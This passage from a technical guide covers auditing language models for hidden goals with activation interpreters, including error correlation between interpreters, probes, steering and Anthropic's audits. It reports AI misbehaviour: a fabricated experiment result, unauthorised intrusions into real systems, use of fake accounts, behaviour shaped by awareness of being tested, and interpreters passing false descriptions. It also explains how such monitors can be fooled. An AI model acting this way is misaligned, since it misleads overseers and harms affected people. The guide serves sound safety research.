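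If the two sets of cases were similar, the second examiner agreed with about 30 in every 100 conclusions only because they knew what the first examiner had concluded. Those 30 weren't necessarily wrong. The study used real cases, so nobody knew the correct answers, and the disagreements were about the strength of the evidence, which competent examiners can judge differently.

Knowing the first examiner's conclusion had a larger effect when that examiner ranked higher, for example by having permission to testify in court. The odds that a proposed conclusion became the final one were also about 2.5 times higher when it came from a higher-status examiner.

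Scurich and Albright call non-blind verification "worse than ineffective" because it gives the impression that several people reached a conclusion independently. They describe a 2023 proficiency test in which about 20% of the difficult comparisons ended in a false match. One examiner who made such a mistake reported that it had been verified by a colleague who knew the examiner's answer. In Rhode Island, all three firearms examiners at a crime laboratory made or verified the same false identification, according to *Report of Findings RISCL*, a review of the laboratory's cases. The reviewer attributed the mistake to a lack of diligence, while Scientific American reported that non-blind verification had compounded it. The cartridge cases differed in ways that should have ruled out a match immediately, so a fresh examiner would have had a good chance of noticing.

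The second interpreter should receive the activation but not the first interpreter's description. The person or model that judges the two descriptions shouldn't know which interpreter produced which. Otherwise, that judge might defer to the larger or better-known model, as the laboratories deferred to senior examiners.

### What a blind second examiner catches

In *Accuracy and reliability of forensic latent fingerprint decisions* (2011), Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues gave 169 fingerprint examiners about 100 pairs of prints each, from a pool of 744 challenging pairs. In 4,083 comparisons of prints from different fingers, the examiners declared six false matches, each on a different pair. On five of those pairs, a large majority of the other examiners correctly excluded a match, and on the sixth most said "inconclusive". A blind second examiner would therefore very probably have caught all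 six errors.

Missed matches were much more common. Examiners excluded the true source in 7.5% of comparisons, and 85% of them did so at least once. On some prints, almost every examiner was wrong. For example, when the reference print was badly distorted, 15 of 18 examiners excluded the right finger. They made the same mistake without seeing each other's answers, because they all had the same poor evidence.

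A follow-up study, *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners* (Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues, 2012), retested 72 of the examiners about seven months later without telling them they had seen the prints before. The examiners repeated 68 of their 226 wrong exclusions, or 30%. The researchers estimate that a different examiner would have repeated 19%.

| Who checks the exclusion | Wrong exclusions that remain |
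|---|---|
| Nobody | 8.8% |
| The same examiner, months later | 2.7% |
| Another examiner, blind | 1.7% |
| Another examiner, if errors were independent | 0.8% |

The last row is the square of the first, which is the rate expected if the two examiners' errors were independent. A colleague checking blind catches most wrong exclusions but misses about twice as many as that rate predicts. Some of the benefit comes from differences in skill, because a few examiners make a disproportionate share of the mistakes and a colleague picked at random is likely to be better than they are.

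Ulery and colleagues point out that verifiers who check only matches know what the first examiner concluded. Laboratories should give them a mix of matches, exclusions and inconclusive results. Auditors need the same mix because an interpreter that receives only suspicious activations won't detect the pattern, but the person reading its output will.

The mix also lets the second interpreter catch secrets the first one missed. Under the guidelines that Ulery and colleagues describe, laboratories had to verify matches but not exclusions, although wrong exclusions were far more common than false matches. An auditor who sends the second interpreter only what the first one flagged will catch false alarms but no missed secrets. The auditor should therefore also send it a random sample of activations in which the first interpreter found nothing.

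Even two interpreters with very different training will probably both miss a secret if they read a layer where it is hard to detect. Torrielli and colleagues' oracle for Qwen3.6-27B named far fewer secret words from the middle layer than from a later one. The second interpreter should therefore read at least one other layer.

### The reconstructor as a verifier

An NLA seems to have its own verifier in the reconstructor. If the verbalizer's description were false, one might expect the reconstruction to fail.

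But the reconstructor isn't independent of the verbalizer. The two share their starting weights and warm-start analyses, and the reconstructor then trains on the verbalizer's descriptions. If the verbalizer always describes Korean court records as Chinese tax records, the reconstructor can learn to turn that description into the activation for Korean court records, and the verbalizer then earns its reward with a false description.

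In experiments on Qwen2.5-7B, an NLA warm-started on deliberately false analyses reconstructed activations almost as well as the control, although 99.3% of its claims were implausible. The researchers say "implausible" because they could check claims only against the text, not against what the model computed.

After the warm start, the NLA that started from false analyses had an FVE of 0.33, compared with 0.61 for the control. Reinforcement learning closed almost all of that gap but raised the share of plausible claims only from 0.08% to 0.7%. The verbalizer and reconstructor had learned to pass information through mostly false statements, helped by the correctly quoted final token.

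In the Carthage experiments, reconstruction soon removed both the fixed closing sentence and a subtler addition, in which Claude worked a love of Carthage into its analyses, for instance by comparing a list to the city's merchant networks. The share of descriptions mentioning Carthage fell to 9% within 100 rounds and 0.6% within 200. But a false claim can survive if it varies with the text, because it then carries information about the activation.

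Those experiments used a small model. Anthropic's NLA for Opus 4.6 is more accurate, though the text supports only 28% of its claims about named entities. It reconstructs activations less well than the NLAs for two smaller Claude models but scores best on four of five tests of what its descriptions reveal. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn that the models differ too much for a reliable comparison. Still, FVE is a poor way to rank NLAs by truthfulness.

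They also tested whether the reconstructor can separate true claims from false ones. They deleted one claim at a time from the Opus 4.6 NLA's descriptions and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. Deleting true claims worsened it more than deleting false ones, and deleting false claims related to the text worsened it more than deleting unrelated false claims. These differences appeared on average but were noisy in individual transcripts, and the researchers call the reconstructor "only a weak per-claim verifier".

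Repetition is another clue to whether a claim is true. The researchers ran the NLA on the last ten tokens of each text and counted how often a claim about the final token also appeared at the earlier ones. Claims that recurred were more often true, so the researchers give them more weight. But all ten descriptions come from the same verbalizer, so a false claim that it tends to make will recur too. Both results are about claims that the researchers could check against the text, and they might not hold for claims about a hidden motive.

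The verbalizer and reconstructor might also develop a hidden code, where word choice or order carries information that a human reader wouldn't notice. To test for this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased descriptions, shuffled their bullet points and translated them into French before giving them to the reconstructor. FVE fell only slightly, and the drop did not grow during training. Removing contradictions or cutting the text to two or three sentences reduced FVE much more, but these edits also remove ordinary information.

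The results are good evidence against a code that depends on exact wording. They don't rule out false statements that the reconstructor has learned to interpret, because a false claim keeps its meaning when translated into French. The NLA that started from false analyses might well pass all three tests.

A more independent check would use a reconstructor that never trained with the verbalizer under audit. The auditor could train one on descriptions that people had checked, then give it the verbalizer's text. If it did far worse than the original reconstructor, the original pair might be relying on private conventions. A difference in writing style could also lower the new reconstructor's score, so the auditor would need to compare that score with the one it gets on text from an NLA whose descriptions are known to be accurate.

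### How often different models make the same mistake

Because the reconstructor is a weak verifier, an auditor may prefer a second interpreter from another model family. Nobody has published a large study of how often such interpreters make the same mistakes, but researchers have studied this in the models they come from.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models give the same wrong answer, using multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards. On one, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On the other, with 349 models and 12,032 questions, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models agreed on wrong answers more often when they shared a developer or an architecture. More accurate models also agreed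 on wrong answers more often, even after the researchers accounted for those similarities.

Models from different companies can be very similar. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, though the researchers knew of no public connection between them.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a measure that corrects for accuracy. Two unrelated models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on 81% of questions, so high agreement between them says little about whether they think alike. The measure is

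$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}},$$

where $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the observed agreement, calculated from the probabilities that the models give to each answer, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the agreement expected from independent models of the same accuracy. A score of 0 means no more agreement than expected, and 1 means complete agreement. Among 130 models, more accurate ones had higher scores, even though the researchers compared only models from different developers.

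Goel and colleagues also found that models acting as judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them. Qwen2.5-72B judged 71% of the smaller Qwen2.5-7B's answers correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although Llama was more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% against 41%). The link between similarity and marks remained for all nine judges after the researchers controlled for accuracy. They did not show that similarity causes the higher marks. Still, an auditor who asks a Qwen model to choose between a Qwen interpreter and a Llama interpreter should expect some favouritism.

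Later studies report how strongly models' errors correlate. A correlation of 0 means that knowing one model's mistakes doesn't help predict another's, and 1 means that the models' mistakes always coincide.

| Study | Task | Same model sampled again | Same family | Different families |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) | Reasoning problems | 0.68 | 0.52 | 0.47 |
| *Hidden Clones* (2026) | Questions for vision-language models | not reported | 0.67 | 0.53 |
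| *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) | Forecasts | not reported | not reported | 0.77 |

The errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini correlate at 0.77 on average, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. In *Hidden Clones*, 17 models had the statistical power of fewer than three independent ones.

In *LLMs as a Jury*, replacing a second sample from the same model with one from another model in the same family lowered the correlation by 0.16, and using a model from a different family lowered it by only another 0.05. On panels of equally strong frontier models, combining different models barely improved accuracy over sampling the same ones repeatedly.

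*Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) found that changing model family didn't help in one case, because its Gemma judge and larger Qwen judge made more similar errors than two Qwen judges of different sizes. Second stages helped most when they paired a model that tended to withhold a verdict with one that gave verdicts readily. Replacing the larger Qwen judge with the combination whose errors overlapped least with that judge's gained 10.0 points, while using the combination that overlapped most gained 3.0. Only six combinations were tested, but the results suggest that auditors should measure how models' errors differ before switching to a new family.

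Software engineers face a similar problem when they use several AI-written programs as backups for each other. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes research in which combining models made failures less correlated, but reliability improved less than half as much as it would have if the failures were independent. The choice of models mattered far more than the programming language or prompt. Models from different vendors can fail together because the vendors train them on overlapping public data, build on common base models and target the same benchmarks.

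Two interpreters may make the same mistake slightly less often if their tasks take different forms. In *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026), language models turned programming tasks into formal specifications. When two specifications in the same formal language were both wrong, they had the same wrong meaning 25.2% of the time on one benchmark and 10.1% on another. When the two were in different languages, the rates fell to 21.9% and 5.7%. By analogy, an auditor might pair an NLA with an activation oracle, since they differ in objective, training data and output.

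Interpreters trained from the same base weights can also have different blind spots, as Bersia and Gaintseva's "leaf" and "moon" oracles did. For that kind of error, an auditor would gain more from training the second interpreter on different activations than from using a different model family.

### What a second interpreter adds

The following illustration uses invented error rates. Let $m_1$ and $m_2$ be the shares of secrets that two interpreters miss, and $\rho$ the correlation between their misses. The share that both miss is

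$$P(\text{both miss}) = m_1 m_2 + \rho\sqrt{m_1(1-m_1)\,m_2(1-m_2)}.$$

If each misses 20% and their misses are independent, both miss 4%. At a correlation of 0.5, they miss

$$0.2 \times 0.2 + 0.5 \times 0.16 = 0.12,$$

or 12%, three times as many. At 0.7, which is close to sampling the same model again, they miss 15%. An interpreter that misses 45% on its own but correlates at only 0.1 with the first brings the joint figure down to 11%. So a much weaker interpreter can be the better partner if its mistakes are different enough.

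However, a second interpreter also adds false alarms. Suppose an auditor examines 1,000 transcripts, of which 100 conceal something and 900 are honest. Each interpreter raises a false alarm on 5% of the honest transcripts, and the two interpreters' false alarms are as strongly correlated as their misses. The table shows how many transcripts the auditor would flag if one report of concealment were enough, and how many if both interpreters had to report it.

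| Second interpreter | Correlation | Either: concealing | Either: honest | Both: concealing | Both: honest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 80 | 45 | – | – |
| Misses 20% | 0 | 96 | 88 | 64 | 2 |
| Misses 20% | 0.5 | 88 | 66 | 72 | 24 |
| Misses 20% | 0.7 | 85 | 58 | 75 | 32 |
| Misses 45% | 0.1 | 89 | 83 | 46 | 7 |

The weaker interpreter in the last row finds four more concealing transcripts than the similar one above it, but also raises 25 more false alarms. If it raised false alarms on 15% of honest transcripts, as a weak interpreter might, the auditor would have 166 honest transcripts to clear. Whether the extra detections justify the extra false alarms depends on how bad a missed secret is compared with a wasted investigation.

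Requiring both interpreters to agree removes many false alarms but misses more secrets than using one interpreter alone. An auditor who cares most about missing secrets shouldn't dismiss a finding just because the second interpreter disagrees.

Using the correlations from *LLMs as a Jury*, two interpreters that each miss 20% would both miss 14.9% if the second were a fresh sample from the first, 12.3% if it came from the same family, and 11.5% if it came from another family. But if the interpreter from another family missed more than about 31% on its own, sampling the first interpreter again would work at least as well. This matters because translating activations between families can reduce accuracy.

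That comparison treats all misses alike, which overstates the value of resampling. If an interpreter has learned in training not to name a particular secret, further samples will keep missing it. An interpreter with different training might find it, even if it does worse on average.

The fingerprint examiners' results imply much lower correlations, about 0.11 between two examiners and 0.23 between one examiner's first and second attempts. But a correlation depends on the test as well as on who takes it. If a test mixes very easy cases with nearly impossible ones, everyone will succeed and fail on the same items. So auditors can't measure $\rho$ on a benchmark and assume it will be the same when interpreters look for hidden motives.

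Auditors can estimate how correlated the two interpreters' errors are by testing both on the same model organisms, which are models with planted secrets, and counting the secrets that both miss. Twenty organisms are too few. If each interpreter misses 20% of the secrets, the expected number of shared misses is about one if the errors are independent and two or three if their correlation is 0.5, a difference that could easily arise by chance. With 200 organisms, the expected counts are 8 and 24. The organisms should also come from several training methods, since the method affects how easy a secret is to find.

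Assuming the interpreters are independent is most dangerous when both find nothing. In the illustration, a transcript starts with a 10% chance of concealing something. After one interpreter finds nothing, the chance is 2.3%. After the second also finds nothing, the chance is 1.4% if the correlation between the interpreters is 0.5. An auditor who assumed independence would calculate 0.5%.

### When the interpreters disagree

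A majority vote among many interpreters may discard the right answer. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), 98.4% of questions were answered correctly by at least one of 15 models, but their majority vote was right on 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average, so the wrong answer could easily win the vote.

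With two interpreters, the auditor can use their measured error rates to decide how much each report should count. For the weaker second interpreter in the last row of the table, the results are:

| Who reports concealment | Chance that the transcript conceals something |
|---|---|
| Both interpreters | 88% |
| Only the stronger one | 47% |
| Only the weaker one | 19% |
| Neither | 1.3% |

If only the weaker interpreter reports concealment, the probability of concealment rises from 10% to nearly 20%. That is too low to conclude that the model is concealing something, but high enough to justify investigating further. The auditor should set the threshold for further investigation before seeing any results, so that nobody can dismiss an awkward report because the other interpreter didn't confirm it.

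When one interpreter reports concealment and the other finds nothing, the auditor should first repeat both readings in fresh runs. If the report appears in only one run out of ten, the disagreement may be random variation. If the disagreement persists, the auditor should test whether the second interpreter can detect similar secrets planted at the same layer. If it misses nearly all of them, it provides almost no evidence against the first interpreter's report.

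The auditor should save each interpreter's reading before the interpreters discuss the case. Otherwise, they might agree because one has persuaded the other, and the auditor couldn't recover their independent judgments. If a judge model compares the readings, hiding their source doesn't remove its bias toward familiar-sounding answers, so the auditor should also test the judge on pairs of readings whose accuracy is known.

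Agreement between the two interpreters also needs checking, because if both answer a yes-or-no question wrongly, their answers will always match. A shared "yes" is therefore weaker evidence than two open-ended descriptions that independently name the same unusual motive.

If the two interpreters still disagree after these checks, the auditor needs evidence that doesn't come from an interpreter. Until the auditor has it, the result is inconclusive, and the audit report should include both original readings.

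## Confirming a reading by other means and assembling the audit

Two interpreters may agree because both detected the same thing or because both made the same mistake. To find out which, the auditor needs a method that doesn't rely on a language model's description of an activation. Anthropic's researchers used several such methods when they audited Claude Opus 4.6 before its release.

### Checks that don't use an interpreter

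A linear probe turns an activation $h$ into a single score,

$$s = w \cdot h + b,$$

where the auditor learns the vector $w$ and the number $b$ from labelled examples. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think that such a simple calculation has less room than a verbalizer to invent information. It can also miss information that the model stores in a more complicated form. To train a probe for deception, the auditor needs examples of deception, so a probe can test a suspicion but rarely suggests a new one.

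A successful probe shows that information is present in the activations, but Barez and colleagues urge researchers to be careful about what they conclude from that. The audited model's activations may encode that a request looks like a test without this changing its answer.

Steering tests whether the information affects behaviour. The auditor adds a vector $\Delta$ to the activation while the subject is running,

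$$h \;\rightarrow\; h + \alpha\,\|h\|\,\frac{\Delta}{\|\Delta\|},$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number, with a formula in the system prompt that rewarded even ones. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, but the NLA descriptions did. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions, turned both versions into activations with the reconstructor, and added the difference at one token. The model then gave odd numbers much more often, and a random vector had less effect.

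The reconstructor trained alongside the verbalizer, so this test isn't fully independent of the interpreter. An auditor can avoid the problem by taking $\Delta$ from the subject's activations on two contrasting prompts. The behaviour also changed with small details of the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

| Check | What it can confirm | What it depends on |
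|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | The activation contains information about a chosen property | Labelled examples of that property |
| Steering | Changing the information changes the behaviour | The source of the vector, the layer and the strength |
| Attribution graph | Which internal features contributed to one output | A dictionary of features learned from the subject, and people's labels for them |
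| Changed prompts | Which part of the input causes the behaviour | The auditor's choice of edits |
| Training data | Where the behaviour could have come from | The developer's records and a good idea of what to search for |

### Replies in Russian

In one of the conversations where an early version of Opus 4.6 switched from English to Russian, the user's mention of vodka did not seem to trigger the switch. The NLA descriptions referred to Russian before the word appeared, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne".

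The descriptions suggested that the model was looking for signs of the user's "real" native language. The researchers guessed that someone had translated foreign prompts into English for the training data but left the responses in the original language. A model trained on such pairs would learn to infer the original language from faint clues. The researchers later found training data that matched their guess.

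This is good confirmation, because the guess predicted a specific and unusual defect before anyone found it. But it doesn't prove that the defect caused the behaviour. To show that, the researchers would have had to retrain the model without the faulty examples and see the foreign replies disappear, which they don't report doing. The champagne test shows only that the foreign replies didn't depend on the word "vodka".

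An outside auditor with the same NLA but no access to the training data would have had to stop at the guess.

### The ignored tool result

In the rigged calculator case, Opus 4.6 reported the correct answer, 491, although its tool had returned 492. The NLA descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 before it called the tool and then relied on its own answer.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked this with an attribution graph, which uses gradients to estimate how much each feature in a sparse autoencoder contributed to a particular output. Features for numbers ending in 91 were active while the model was still reading the question. The model's reply drew on both its own answer and the tool's, but more strongly on its own.

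The graph supports the account of where 491 came from, but it can't show what the mentions of deception in the descriptions meant. The researchers inferred from the timing of those mentions that the model hadn't planned to deceive. The inference is reasonable, but no other method confirmed it.

Changing the prompt might help show why the model stayed silent. The system prompt had told the model to report tool results accurately, but had also said that those results were hidden from the user for security reasons. If the model disclosed the conflict once the auditor removed the part about hidden results, its earlier silence would look more like obedience to the prompt than an attempt to mislead.

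### Unspoken awareness of being tested

Nobody can directly observe whether a model believes it is being tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues made three changes that should raise or lower that belief, and checked whether the NLA readings moved in the same direction. A grader model decided which descriptions counted as signs of awareness. Two of the researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the grader model on 97% of them.

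| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Tests compared with real use | Readings exceeded 5% on 10 of 16 sets of tests, and on seven of those ten the model never mentioned a test in writing |
| Steering towards or away from awareness | Readings rose and fell as expected on all six sets of tests |
| More realistic prompts | Readings were equal or lower on all 11 sets of tests, though several differences were within the noise |

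Anthropic gives some of the individual rates. The readings showed awareness on 26% of problems from the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, in 16% of runs of a test for destructive actions while coding, and in under 1% of real conversations on claude.ai.

Two of the three changes share a weakness. Test prompts look different from real ones, and so do prompts that Claude has rewritten to be more realistic. The verbalizer began as a copy of Opus 4.6, so it may recognise a famous benchmark from traces of the text and mention a test even if the subject didn't make that connection. One description that counted as showing awareness referred to the "swebench task format".

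Steering avoids this problem because the prompt stays the same. But it adds a vector for "this is a test" to the activations that the NLA then reads. A rise in the readings shows that the NLA can detect that vector, but the vector may not have been there before the researchers added it. All three results together make it likely that the readings track something real.

The researchers recommend using the rates only to compare one condition with another, not as measurements of belief. A rate of 20% doesn't mean that the model suspected a test 20% of the time, and the rule of counting a transcript if any of 50 descriptions mentions a test is arbitrary.

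### What Anthropic does now

Anthropic reported in the system card for Opus 4.6 (the document it publishes with each model) that it was experimenting with activation oracles, attribution graphs and sparse autoencoders. By the second half of 2026, interpreters had become a regular part of its audits.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, describes the procedure. An investigator built from Claude uses an NLA to search a transcript for places where the activations differ from what the model wrote. Claude groups the findings into patterns, and people review the groups. Anthropic used the same kind of procedure for Claude Opus 5.

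All the activations in that analysis came from an early snapshot of the model, whereas most of the card's other tests used the final version. The readings therefore can't reveal anything that later training added. Anthropic's monitoring had already flagged the transcripts as concerning. Using such transcripts makes sense for explaining known bad behaviour, but a hidden goal that had not yet caused any would be easy to miss.

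In one example, the model rewrote the computer opponent in a browser game and wrote that its second version "wins decisively" in its runs, although it could not run code. The NLA described the passage as an invented account of an experiment. Anyone with the transcript can confirm that the claim was false. The reading also implies that the model knew it was false, which is harder to confirm because a verbalizer that recovered enough of the text could have inferred from the text alone that the experiment was invented.

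Anthropic's published analysis mentions human review as its check on the findings, but doesn't report a second interpreter, readings of ordinary transcripts for comparison, or steering to test whether the states affected behaviour. Anthropic concluded that none of the patterns pointed to significant misalignment.

In the November 2026 audit of Claude Mythos 5.2, an investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each transcript, and a judge model rated the evidence from 1 to 10 (cheema, 2026, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*). A score of 6 or more means the readings connect awareness of a test to a concrete choice the model made. Mythos 5.2 reached that level in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

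cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how this awareness changed the model's behaviour. The objection is fair. If a model behaves well in 43% of tests partly because it suspects a test, its good behaviour there says less about how it will act in real use. Steering the model away from awareness and repeating the tests would give a rough estimate.

Anthropic's documents don't show whether Google, OpenAI or Meta use activation interpreters before a release.

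### Whether a company can audit its own model

Anthropic's pipeline audits Claude, uses Claude as the starting point for the interpreter, and has Claude investigate and sort the findings. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) also includes Claude's review of the risk assessment. A developer could use a different model of its own for one of these roles, but models from the same developer give the same wrong answers more often than models from different developers do, and they may favour each other.

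Anthropic has measured that favouritism. It asked Claude to grade transcripts of bad behaviour, sometimes telling it that Claude had written them and sometimes that another company's model had. Mythos 5.1 was only 0.1 points out of 10 more lenient when it believed the author was Claude. The test used a grader that was told the author's name, which an auditor can hide, and it didn't measure what an interpreter might leave out.

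A separate model from the same company is therefore independent enough to help look for problems, since people can check whatever it finds, but not to support a claim that there are none. Using another company's model would reduce the technical overlap, but the developer would still choose which transcripts to examine and what to publish.

A review by METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, shows how much an outside review depends on its terms. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of that report, so they could assess Anthropic's argument but not examine activations or choose transcripts themselves. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed parts of it, but did neither. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models'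 abilities were limited, but they considered the report far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment.

METR later got much closer access. Anthropic announced on October 15 that six METR staff would have nearly the same access to its internal systems as its own risk team, and that it could not veto their published risk analysis, according to *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026).

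A reviewer with more access may still be unable to publish some of the evidence it sees. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), to avoid helping other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose that the removed material mattered, so readers know where they have to trust METR's judgment.

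Closer access also made it possible for reviewers to disagree with the company. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

By contrast, METR (2026) tested Opus 5.5's capabilities before its release through an interface it could use for ten business days. Anthropic could edit the summary, which doesn't assess the model's alignment. An auditor should not cite a review like this as outside confirmation that a model has no hidden goal.

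Outside review can help even before the reviewer has read anything. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 141,000 transcripts that found three cases in which Claude had broken into real computer systems during tests. While collecting transcripts for METR, Anthropic's staff noticed a set the search had missed, which contained a fourth case.

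A second organisation may also explain the same behaviour differently. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions that affected real people in 9 of 43 test runs by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. Newer models behaved better. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether better training or awareness of being tested explains the improvement. An activation interpreter could help settle this, but if Anthropic alone ran it, the institute would have to take the readings on trust.

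### One audit from start to finish

Suppose a company's coding assistant recommends the company's own cloud service more often than users expect. An outside auditor suspects a hidden goal of raising the company's revenue. A more ordinary explanation is that the assistant was trained on more documentation for that service. All the results below are invented.

Before testing begins, the auditor writes down both explanations, the tests that would distinguish them, and the results that would support each. The company also supplies dated checkpoints and a record of what each stage of training added.

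The auditor uses two interpreters. The first is an NLA made from a checkpoint that predates the suspected behaviour and trained on that checkpoint's activations. The second comes from a different model family and reads a different layer. Its translation module is also trained on the early checkpoint, so neither interpreter can learn to ignore a permanent trace of the goal. The auditor then checks that both still work on the current assistant when the conversation is about cloud services.

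**Controls.** Both interpreters go through the five control tests. The planted secrets include commercial goals, such as favouring a fictional airline. The auditor adds one model that was trained on many texts about the airline but has no goal of promoting it. An interpreter that reports such a goal in this model is mistaking knowledge of the airline for a goal of promoting it.

**Blind reading.** The auditor takes 40 transcripts in which the assistant recommended the service and runs the current assistant and the early checkpoint on the same text. The disclosure protocol hides the labels. The NLA's descriptions mention the company's commercial interest for 14 of the 40 transcripts with the current assistant and 3 with the early checkpoint. Since the text is the same, the difference must come from what training changed.

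**Second reading.** The other interpreter reads activations from the same transcripts at its own layer, without access to the first interpreter's descriptions. It also reads activations from the transcripts in which the NLA found nothing. Its descriptions mention commercial interest for 11 transcripts with the current assistant and 2 with the early checkpoint. The auditor uses the error correlation measured on the planted secrets to decide how much weight to give this agreement.

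The auditor adds a notice to 200 new requests saying that the company has sold its cloud business to a rival. If the assistant has been recommending the service to raise the company's revenue, it should now do so less often, whereas the notice should make no difference if the cause is familiarity with the documentation. In a control condition, the notice says that the cloud business has moved offices. The results show that ownership affects the recommendations: the assistant recommends the service in 60% of the control requests and 31% of those that mention the sale, a difference of 29 percentage points (95% confidence interval about 20 to 38).

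The auditor then derives a steering vector from prompts with and without the sale, and checks whether it changes recommendations more than random vectors of the same size do. Finally, the company searches the data from every stage of training. It might find that raters had preferred answers that named the service.

These results would show that ownership influences the assistant's advice, but not yet that the assistant has a goal, because a narrow habit of recommending whatever the company owns would produce the same numbers. A goal should also lead to other kinds of actions that serve the same purpose. The auditor could test whether the assistant discourages users from cancelling subscriptions, and whether it stops doing so after the sale.

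The audit report should disclose:

- the starting checkpoint, training activations and source of labels for each interpreter, and the snapshot of the subject that it read
- how the auditor chose the transcripts and tokens, and how many there were
- the results of every control and confirmation test, including failures
- the blind readings in their original wording, with a log of later changes
- how many of the checkable claims in the descriptions were false
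- who paid, what access the auditor had, and what the company could edit, remove or veto

### A cheap version and a high-stakes version

Few audits justify all of this. A team that only wants to know whether a suspicion deserves more work can skip most of it, as long as it makes weaker claims.

| | Cheap version | High-stakes version |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Decide whether to investigate further | Inform a release or a public safety claim |
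| Interpreters | One existing interpreter, usually a copy | An NLA from an early checkpoint and one from another family |
| Controls | No activation, activations from other conversations, and a few planted secrets | All five tests, with many planted secrets from several training methods |
| Order of disclosure | A script hides the labels, and the reader saves notes before seeing the transcript | A case manager runs the full protocol |
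| Second reading | Fresh runs of the same interpreter | A blind reading by the other interpreter at another layer |
| Confirmation | Changed prompts | Changed prompts, steering and training data, with probes or attribution graphs where they fit |
| Who runs it | The developer's own staff | An outside team with access to the internals and the right to publish |
| Strongest conclusion | The suspicion is worth pursuing, or this audit found no support for it | The tested settings do or don't show evidence of the goal |

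If the pared-down audit has room for only one confirmation test, that test should be changing the prompts. It requires no access to the model's internals, and a well-chosen edit can distinguish between two explanations that might look much the same in an interpreter's output.

In either version, a single failed search is weak evidence that the model has no hidden goal. In Anthropic's test with the sycophantic Haiku 3.5 organism, agents with an NLA but no training data found the hidden motive in 12% to 15% of attempts, compared with less than 3% for agents without an NLA. At 13% per attempt, ten fresh attempts would find that motive at least once about 75% of the time. With a different model and a different goal, the chance per attempt could be zero. Repeating the search also increases the risk of a false alarm. If each attempt wrongly reports a goal 2% of the time, ten attempts will produce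 at least one false report about 18% of the time.

### When to distrust the interpreter

In the cloud example, the clearest reason to set the readings aside would be that the NLA reports commercial interest as often for the early checkpoint as for the current assistant. The reports would then be coming from the text or from the interpreter's own knowledge. The auditor should also set the readings aside if the NLA reports a motive for the model that has only read about the airline, or if it misses most of the planted goals. In the last case, its reports may still be worth following up, but the lack of a report would not be evidence that a goal is absent.

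A conflict between the readings and the results of changing the prompts is harder to interpret. Suppose both interpreters report commercial interest, but the notice about the sale doesn't change the recommendations. The assistant may represent the company's interest without acting on it, or it may have disbelieved the notice. The auditor should rewrite the notice more plausibly and check the readings for signs that the assistant suspected a test. If the recommendations still don't change, the auditor should reject the claim that commercial interest drives them, even if both interpreters continue to report it.

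A failed steering test is weaker evidence against a reading. In the rhyming experiment, Opus 4.6 didn't change its rhyme when Fraser-Taliente and colleagues replaced an activation outright instead of adding a vector to it. The same replacement worked on Haiku 3.5, with an NLA for the layer where earlier research had located the planning. The auditor should therefore try other layers and strengths before concluding that the reading was wrong.
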